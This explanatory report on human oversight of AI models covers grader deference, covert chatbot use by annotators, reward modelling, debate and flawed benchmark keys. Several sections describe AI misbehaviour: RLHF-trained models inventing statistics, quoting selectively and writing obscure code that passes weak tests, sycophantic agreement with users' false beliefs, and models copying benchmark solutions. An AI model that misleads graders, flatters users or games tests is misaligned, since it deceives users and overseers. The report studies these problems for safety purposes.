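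Yi argues that showing people two conflicting answers also makes them less likely to anchor on one. The task also favoured the method, since the correct answer was printed on the page. The method relies on two models rarely making the same mistake, but Sonnet and Gemini were often both wrong on Shi and colleagues' oversight questions. Yi proposes randomly checking accepted answers to watch for shared errors.

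Yi could show that the labels were good by comparing them with a reference from people who had not seen the models' output. A developer can check ordinary grading work in the same way. Well-qualified people would label a random sample of items, including ones where graders accepted the model's suggestion, with plenty of time and no suggestions. The developer would then score two sets of ordinary labels against this reference, one from graders who saw suggestions and one from graders who didn't. If the suggestions help, the first set should be closer to the reference. If graders are only copying, the first set will be closer to the model's suggestions but no closer to the reference.

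The sample has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. A few hundred items would be enough to detect a gain of ten points, but could easily miss the 2.5 points in the example. The developer should also check accuracy separately on the items the model got wrong, because a loss there may not show in overall accuracy. These checks assume that the reference is right.

For the New York conversations, the best reference labels depend on the purpose. The community workers who wrote the list of themes had also labelled quotes, and they knew what each theme was supposed to mean. If labels made with GPT-4's suggestions matched theirs better than unaided labels did, that would be good evidence that GPT-4 had helped. But a researcher who wants to know how ordinary readers understand the quotes needs labels from unaided readers, even if those labels are less consistent.

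### Graders who use a model without saying so

In all these experiments, the researchers knew who had seen a suggestion. But some paid workers consult a chatbot on their own, and the developer may then treat their labels as independent human judgement.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first widely cited estimate of how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around the start of June 2023, they paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They received 46 summaries and trained a classifier to recognise ones written by ChatGPT. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

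In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) put the figure at around 30% on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The summaries that seemed to come from a model were more alike, but they also kept more of the important keywords (40% compared with 31%). Someone who only needs a good summary might prefer them, but they are a poor choice for studying how people summarise, which was the purpose of the original task.

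More recent estimates of model use differ widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They flagged anyone who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. On the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but they could not confirm individual cases. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some accounts may have belonged to the same group of people.

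These figures come from tasks that involve writing. A grader who only has to click "Accurate" or "Inaccurate" saves less effort by asking a chatbot, so the rates could be lower, but they could be higher on questions that the grader can't answer. To apply the two rates to the majority of five in the constructed example, suppose that graders who use a chatbot always copy its verdict, and that it makes the same mistakes as the model they are grading. If 8% of graders used a chatbot, the majority would catch 82.3% of the model's errors instead of 89.6%. If 83.7% did, the majority would catch 1.5%.

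Some people who train commercial models almost certainly use AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) is the original 404 Media report on the OpenAI contractors who were fired for this. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time", according to International Business Times, which adds that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. These are individual accounts and don't establish how common the practice is.

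HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist interviews with people who train AI models about using chatbots in their work. One woman, afraid of losing her income, began by having a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, then found it easier to put everything through it. Another worker said that only careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. A third had used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

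Academic researchers face the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid online workers for written answers. Their most common purpose was to evaluate the output of AI models. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. Most of the 44 excluded such answers, but about one in seven kept some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

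The common warning signs of AI use are unreliable. Of the 44 researchers, 64% had taken unusually fast work as a sign, but the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although chance could explain the difference. Flagged participants also did worse on a simple reading question that current chatbots answer correctly, probably because they used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

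Blocking copy and paste had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Blocking also removes the best evidence of who used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use, asking people at the start not to use AI, and asking at the end whether they did. On Prolific, the number of flagged participants fell from four in 50 to none when the survey included a request not to use AI, but a change this small could be due to chance. The request may also deter AI agents that fill in web forms by themselves. In February 2026, agents from Anthropic and Google always refused to complete the survey when it requested human answers, while Perplexity's completed it in seven of 30 attempts.

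None of these methods works well when a grader reads a chatbot's verdict in another window and clicks the matching button. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose examining the labels themselves. The developer collects a model's labels for the same items, then measures how much workers agree with one another beyond what the model's labels would predict. Two workers who both copy the model always agree, but the model's labels fully explain their agreement.

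A simplified version works in the constructed example. Two independent graders each object to 35% of the model's answers. If their objections were unrelated, both would object to the same answer 12.3% of the time. They actually do so 16.3% of the time, because both tend to notice real errors. This four-point excess is evidence that they are judging the answers. It falls to one point if each defers on a different random half of the questions, and to zero if they always defer.

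This simple version fails if both graders defer on the same half. All their objections then fall in the other half, which raises the excess to about five points and makes them look more informative than graders who never defer. Zhang and colleagues use a more complex score and establish conditions under which it works. A developer could check for this failure by calculating the excess separately for easy and hard questions, since graders who defer only on the hard ones would show no excess there.

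## What a model learns when its graders are mistaken or defer

Developers also train models on graders' labels. If enough graders mark "The canal opened in 1859" as "Accurate", the next version of the chatbot may output this claim more often.

### From approvals to a reward

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on yes-or-no approvals. A reward model learns to predict these decisions and scores each new answer by the probability that a grader would approve it. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Nobody looks up the right answer at any step, so an answer's correctness can affect training only by affecting whether graders approve it.

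Suppose a share *b* of graders believe that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and the rest correctly believe it was 1869. Each grader defers with probability *d* and approves whatever date the chatbot gives. Otherwise they approve only the date they believe. If the reward model predicts approval perfectly, the rewards are

reward for 1869 = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*)

reward for 1859 = *d* + (1 − *d*)*b*

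Subtracting the second from the first gives the reward gap:

gap = (1 − *d*)(1 − 2*b*)

Training makes the true date more likely when the gap is positive and the false date more likely when it is negative. The table's last column shows how much, using a formula for idealised training from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). In this formula, training multiplies the odds of the true date by *e*^(*β* × gap), where *β* measures how hard the developer optimises. The table assumes that *β* is 10 and that the chatbot gives each date half the time before training.

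| Graders who believe 1859 (*b*) | Deference (*d*) | Reward for 1869 | Reward for 1859 | Gap | Chatbot says 1869 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 27% |
| 60% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 | 99.8% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 95% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

Deference weakens the effect of graders' beliefs, whether those beliefs are false or true. When most graders are wrong, this does some good, but it never makes the gap positive. It also gives little lasting protection, because a developer who doubles *β* at *d* = 0.5 ends up with the same chatbot as one whose graders never defer. When most graders are right, deference makes the gap harder to detect. If it halves the gap, the developer needs about four times as many labels to detect it with the same reliability.

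The gap can change sign if mistaken graders defer more than well-informed ones. With *b* = 0.6, if graders who know the right date never defer, the gap becomes positive once more than a third of the mistaken graders defer. But people may not defer so selectively. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. At those rates the gap would be −0.13.

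Graders may also defer more readily to some answers than to others. Suppose the right date is 1869 and only one grader in five believes it is 1859, but graders defer 90% of the time to a confident answer and 50% of the time to a hesitant one. A confident "1859" then earns an average of 0.92, while a hesitant "1869" earns 0.90. The chatbot learns to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, even though four in five graders know the right date.

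The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open question whether giving more weight to confident raters' labels could improve training. In this example, it would help if deferring graders reported low confidence and most other graders were right. But if 60% of graders confidently believe the answer is 1859, removing the deferring graders moves the gap from −0.1 back to −0.2. Confidence weighting therefore works only if mistaken graders are also less confident.

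### When graders compare two answers

Developers often show graders two answers and ask which is better. A grader who sees "1859" beside "1869" can't approve both, so deferring to the chatbot no longer determines the choice. If graders who would defer pick at random, the share who prefer 1869 is (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*) + *d*/2. With *b* = 0.6, this is 40% without deference, 45% at *d* = 0.5, and 50% when everyone defers, so deference again moves the result towards neutral.

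Graders who don't know the answer may instead follow an assistant's recommendation. If the assistant favours 1869 and half the graders follow it, the share preferring 1869 rises from 40% to 70%. If the assistant favours 1859, the share falls to 20%. Deference in comparisons can therefore move the reward towards the truth or further from it, depending on what graders defer to. If everyone follows the assistant, the reward model learns the assistant's preferences regardless of what the graders believe.

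Comparisons also change the scale of the reward. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds of one beating the other. A 60–40 preference gives a difference of 0.41, and a 98–2 preference gives 3.89. One lopsided comparison can therefore outweigh many close ones.

### Training that made graders less accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a version of Meta's Llama 2 answered two-option questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote Python programs.

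The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific model learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt and choose between two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

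Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers, with the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option of running it. For each task, the evaluators judged answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which answers came from which stage.

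| | Change in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers that graders approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. Assuming it stayed exactly the same, the first two columns show where the graders' extra mistakes came from. On programming, nearly all of these mistakes were approvals of wrong programs. In the first reading condition, graders wrongly approved about 11 more of every 100 answers and wrongly rejected about five more. Those graders had become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to approve.

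The trained reading model invented statistics, quoted selectively, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that people found hard to follow, so they relied on tests, which the programs often passed. The graders spent at least as much time on the trained models' output, but the share who became less accurate ranged from 71% in the first condition to 90% on programming. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

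Good training can also raise the share of errors that graders miss. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which graders catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors, the model has improved, but the share that graders catch falls from 50% to 23%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that optimisation concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The removal of obvious errors can't explain much of the rise in approved errors here, because correctness hardly improved and the last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

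The experiment doesn't separate deference from persuasion, since nobody recorded a judgement before seeing the model's answer.

### A failed replication

The more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), although the stories average about 5,000. According to a check with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. They could not check an answer, so training could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

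When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference, although the newer model and the reasoning may also have helped.

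In the reward-gap model, a reward model without access to the story is like a grader who always defers: the gap in reward between true and false answers is close to zero, so training favours whatever else earns approval. The original experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when nobody can check the answers, the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. It is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because developers normally try to give their models the information needed to answer.

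The original researchers defend the design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that common training software also shortens texts, and say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read it. That is a reasonable scenario to study, but the critics note that the original paper never mentioned these restrictions and presented its setup as standard practice.

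The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming training, test the task-specific reward for reading, or run a new study with human graders. They also accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but consider this separate from training on paid annotators' labels.

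### Rewarding agreement with the user

A user may state a false belief in a question, such as "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859. Is that right?" Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to affirm such beliefs. If graders reward this, the model learns to tell each user what that user already thinks, rather than to repeat one popular mistake to everyone.

According to Shapira and colleagues, an early study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues add that most evidence on how training increases sycophancy is observational, so it doesn't establish whether the reward or the optimisation is responsible.

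Their own analysis separates the two. For a question that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Light optimisation increases agreement if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model. With a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of agreement and *β* at 10, a model that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 88% of the time, while one that starts at 1% ends up at 7%. A model that can already answer correctly and rarely agrees with users' false beliefs therefore changes much less.

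Harm can occur even if graders don't prefer agreement in most comparisons, and it doesn't always occur when they do. Suppose agreeing answers win nine comparisons by 60 to 40 and lose a tenth by 98 to 2, perhaps because that answer endorses something dangerous. The average log-odds then slightly favour correcting the user. Heavy optimisation can still favour agreement, because it selects the highest-scoring answers, and a few agreeing answers may score extremely well.

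Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions with known answers, adding a user's false belief or having the user challenge the answer with "Are you sure?" They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them. Agreement earned the higher average reward on 30–40% of questions. They then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the questions where agreement earned more, and reduced it on the others. Although correction earned the higher average reward on most questions, a developer training on a large mix of them would still teach agreement on about a third.

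The experiment can't show why graders created these rewards. They may like supportive answers even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. In the reward-gap model, if only people who believe 1859 grade these conversations, *b* is 1 and the gap without deference is −1. If independent graders replace them and one in five shares the mistake, the gap is +0.6. Nobody has tested Shapira and colleagues' conjecture directly, but a developer could by having prompt writers and independent graders grade the same answers.

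More preference data of the same kind would not help, because with *b* = 0.6, a million labels would only measure the gap of −0.2 more precisely. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't capture everything a grader values. That claim seems too strong, since the public reward models favoured correcting the user on most questions. Data from graders who have looked up the answer could also change *b*.

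Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, which means 0.2 in the simple example. They cite earlier work in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy, but did not test their own version. A program might detect agreement fairly well, but to apply this penalty the developer must also know that the user is wrong, which is hardest on the questions where graders are mistaken too.

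### Training on questions people can judge

Developers can instead collect labels only where graders are reliable, and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder questions, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. This approach keeps *b* low in the training data, but assumes that the model learns to give true answers. On easy questions, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a grader would believe" lead to the same labels, so developers can't tell from the data which rule the model has learned. The two rules lead to different answers only on the questions the graders couldn't judge.

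Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to judge maths solutions, political statements and computer commands. For comparison, they tested several methods that use no labels.

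None of the methods was reliable. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than ten points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by correctness. The easy-to-hard probe was best at detecting malicious commands after the other methods had been given almost only safe ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance.

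The failures in these tests may not carry over, because developers usually retrain the whole model instead of reading it with a probe, and the Llama models tested were well behind the best available in 2026. But a developer would have trouble finding out whether they do. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly evaluate performance on tasks too hard to supervise, so the developer has to predict how the training will generalise.

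### Weak teachers and strong students

In weak-to-strong training, the developer trains a model on unreliable labels for hard questions and hopes it will become more accurate than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a weak model in place of the human grader and trained a stronger model on its labels. They knew the right answers, so they could check whether the stronger model outperformed the weak one.

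A model can learn to give true answers from partly wrong labels because random mistakes are hard to learn. If a teacher mislabels a random 30% of answers, the student can't predict which ones, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to give the true answer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which labels from a weak teacher elicit features from knowledge the strong student already has.

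A capable student can learn its teacher's systematic mistakes. Suppose the teacher labels canals correctly except that it always confuses the opening date with the start of digging. The student can learn that rule exactly, and will score better in training by repeating the mistake. The method therefore assumes that the teacher's errors look random to the student, or that the truth is much easier to learn than the pattern of errors. A weak model may be a poor stand-in for people here, because a language model has read a great deal of human writing, including many common misconceptions, and so may predict a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's.

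### Labels without human graders

A developer can also leave graders out and have the model label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for a set of labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight, and then repeats these steps:

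1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given all the other labels.
2. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked "True".
3. Keep the change if the overall score improves. Otherwise keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

The score rises when the model can predict each label from the others and falls with each contradiction. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could label everything "True", which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

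| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold labels) |

The last row is the most relevant to graders who can't judge the answer, because people guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time. The misconceptions task is also encouraging, since the model could have given the answers many people believe but mostly did not. However, the questions had been public for years, and the researchers couldn't check whether Llama had seen the answers in training. On the third task, accuracy meant agreement with the majority of four people, so we can't tell from it whether the method corrects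 a mistake that most people share.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model assigned those scores, so any errors in that model also affect the comparison.

The method relies on the model already having the right concept and on that concept standing out. When the researchers secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. Anthropic adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, so it couldn't be used on the several-thousand-page contract.

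Removing graders doesn't remove the influence of human beliefs either. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the hidden supervision in such methods to the pretrained model's prior, the expectations it formed from its training text. If the people who wrote that text often gave the year digging began as the year a canal opened, a full set of wrong canal dates could be as consistent as the right ones, and the model could learn the writers' mistakes instead of the graders'.

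Part of the method's success may come simply from showing models what the task is. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, gave models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. The models apparently knew most of the answers on these tasks and mainly needed to see what was being asked. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that label-free techniques may fail where people's beliefs are consistent, prominent and wrong. Tests by Canavan and colleagues support this concern. Label-free methods often picked up political leaning or a character's opinion instead of the truth, and combining them with easy labelled questions helped only partly.

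### A debate that allows for human error

In debate, people remain involved but answer easier questions. In theoretical versions, two models break a hard question into smaller ones until a person can answer each. If people are systematically wrong about some of the smaller questions, the debate can still reach a false conclusion. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to tolerate some of these mistakes.

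Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, though nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule for rejecting human answers on at most a share *ε* of questions, and he can replace the rejected answers with whatever he likes. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice then wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up no matter which human answers, up to that share, are wrong.

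Suppose *ε* is 1%, and Alice claims that a contract does what the client wanted. If her case depends on a person's reading of one clause, Bob can reject that reading and win. She needs support that spans more than 1% of questions. A commenter on the proposal points out that this may be too much to ask. All the questions that bear on one contract could make up far less than 1% of the questions people might have to answer, so Bob could reject every one of them and defeat even a true claim.

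The limit also depends on how often each question comes up. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, but trained debaters don't choose questions at random. If half of their debates end on questions from that 1%, people will be wrong in half of them. A developer can observe which questions the debaters ask, but still has to assume that people answer enough of those correctly. To estimate *ε*, Irving suggests giving some questions to larger teams of experts with more time, who can sometimes produce more accurate answers to compare against. The comparison won't reveal misconceptions that those teams share.

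## When the model disagrees with the answer key

Suppose the answer key to a history test gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened. A model correctly answers 1869, and the scoring program marks it wrong. An answer key records what its author believed at the time, even though it looks more authoritative than a grader. Anyone who scores by the key is deferring to its author, often without knowing how carefully that person checked the answers.

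### What a disagreement means

Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong, the model's errors are independent of the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. The table compares a weaker model with a stronger one.

| Out of 10,000 questions | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Key right, model wrong | 3,800 | 285 |
| Key wrong, model right | 300 | 485 |
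| Both wrong | 200 | 15 |
| All disagreements | 4,300 | 785 |
| Model is right when they disagree | 7% | 62% |
| Key is wrong when they disagree | 12% | 64% |

When the weaker model disagrees with the answer key, the model is usually wrong, but when the stronger model disagrees with the same key, the error is more often in the key. The Bayesian rule given earlier for a grader and a model implies that the key is more likely to be wrong once the model is more accurate than the key, which here means above 95%.

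A developer can recheck an answer in the key without assuming the model is right. Someone who checked questions at random would look at 20 for every error found. Checking only those where the model disagrees with the key takes about nine questions per error with the weaker model and fewer than two with the stronger one. Even a mediocre model's disagreements are therefore worth checking if each check takes little effort.

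Overwriting the key is riskier. If the developer adopted the stronger model's answer in every disagreement, the key's error rate would fall from 5% to 3%, but that model would then score 100%. The more accurate key would be useless for measuring that model, like the labels that graders produced after seeing a model's suggestions.

If the model shares one of the key's mistakes, as models and people often do, no disagreement will draw attention to it.

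### Two coding tests

Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, comes from a real problem report in an open-source project. The answer key is a set of tests, including ones written for the original programmer's fix. A model writes its own fix without seeing the tests, and its code must pass all of them. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

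OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in February 2026, of 138 of those 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One task's tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

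The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark if the other 362 are sound. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled a detail from the finished software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, so a model that matches a flawed key may have seen the answers.

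OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

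The engineers formed a view before they read the AI's analysis, which is the right order, but they chose their final labels after reading it. They also reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was never their most common label for a task. If OpenAI had mixed in some unflagged tasks, it could have measured how often the engineers call a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter missed.

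Models had reached 80.3% on this test, which is suspiciously high because about a quarter of the tasks have flaws that should mostly make sound solutions fail. That quarter excludes the 9.4% of tasks for which the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Models may have guessed the unstated requirements or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

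### Two expert exams

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them thoroughly. It released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same, so the old key was adequate for comparing models even though it understated how much mathematics they could do.

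*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions that experts wrote across dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos's *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50%, and left the rest open to interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

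Ríos traces the errors to the makers' preference for questions that the leading models of the time failed. The table shows how this can raise the error rate. Suppose 5% of submitted answers are wrong and the makers keep only questions on which a model disagrees with the submitted answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, 12% of the remaining answers are wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, 21% are wrong. Careful review could have removed many of these errors, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

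In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For fixable ones, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts agreed on a final version of 1,143. They could not resolve the other 689. Many faults lay in the wording of the question or in the worked solution, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answer key was wrong. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was faulty.

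### Auditing only the questions a model fails

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model had trouble with. Checking only those tasks is an efficient way to find tests that reject good work, but it can't give a fair score. The next example allows two wrong answers to match. The answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the model gives the same wrong answer on 15 of those.

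| | Questions | Original key | Audit of disagreements only | Audit of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 930 | credit | credit | credit |
| Key right, model wrong | 20 | none | none | none |
| Key wrong, model right | 33 | none | credit | credit |
| Both wrong, same answer | 15 | credit | credit | none |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | none | none | none |
| Model's score | | 94.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% |

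The model's true accuracy is between its score under the original key and its score after the selective audit. Such an audit can raise the model's score but never lower it, because nobody checks the questions where the model gained from a wrong key. It can also distort comparisons, because another model that answers those 15 questions correctly will still lose credit on all of them.

A developer can avoid this by auditing a random sample of all the questions. It is more efficient to check all 55 disagreements and a random 200 of the 945 agreements. If three of the 200 have wrong answers, the developer can estimate that about 14 of the 945 do, and lower the score from 97.8% to 96.4%. That estimate is rough because the sample contains only three errors, and the true number could plausibly be between 3 and about 40.

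The reviewers should also not know which questions the model failed. If they receive only disputed questions, they expect to find mistakes in the key and may accept a weak objection to it. Mixing in undisputed questions, and hiding both the key and the model's answer at first, removes that cue.

These precautions matter most when the auditor's own models take the test. The developer benefits when a failure is attributed to the test, and it can choose when to start and stop looking for errors. OpenAI began its audit of SWE-bench Verified after progress on the test had slowed, but it stopped reporting scores on the test instead of publishing a higher corrected one, and it disclosed that its own model had seen some of the answers. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, several of them in the team that builds its Qwen models. Epoch AI doesn't build leading models, but OpenAI commissioned and owns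 the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can also see the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for testing. These conflicts of interest don't show that the audits are wrong, but an outside group should repeat them on randomly chosen questions.

### Settling a dispute without taking either side's word

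Once a question is open, the developer can give it to experts who have seen neither answer. If they independently arrive at 1869, their agreement is new evidence for that date. If they are unsure, they can compare the two answers side by side, without labels and in random order. Hiding the source is harder with long answers, because experts may recognise a model's style.

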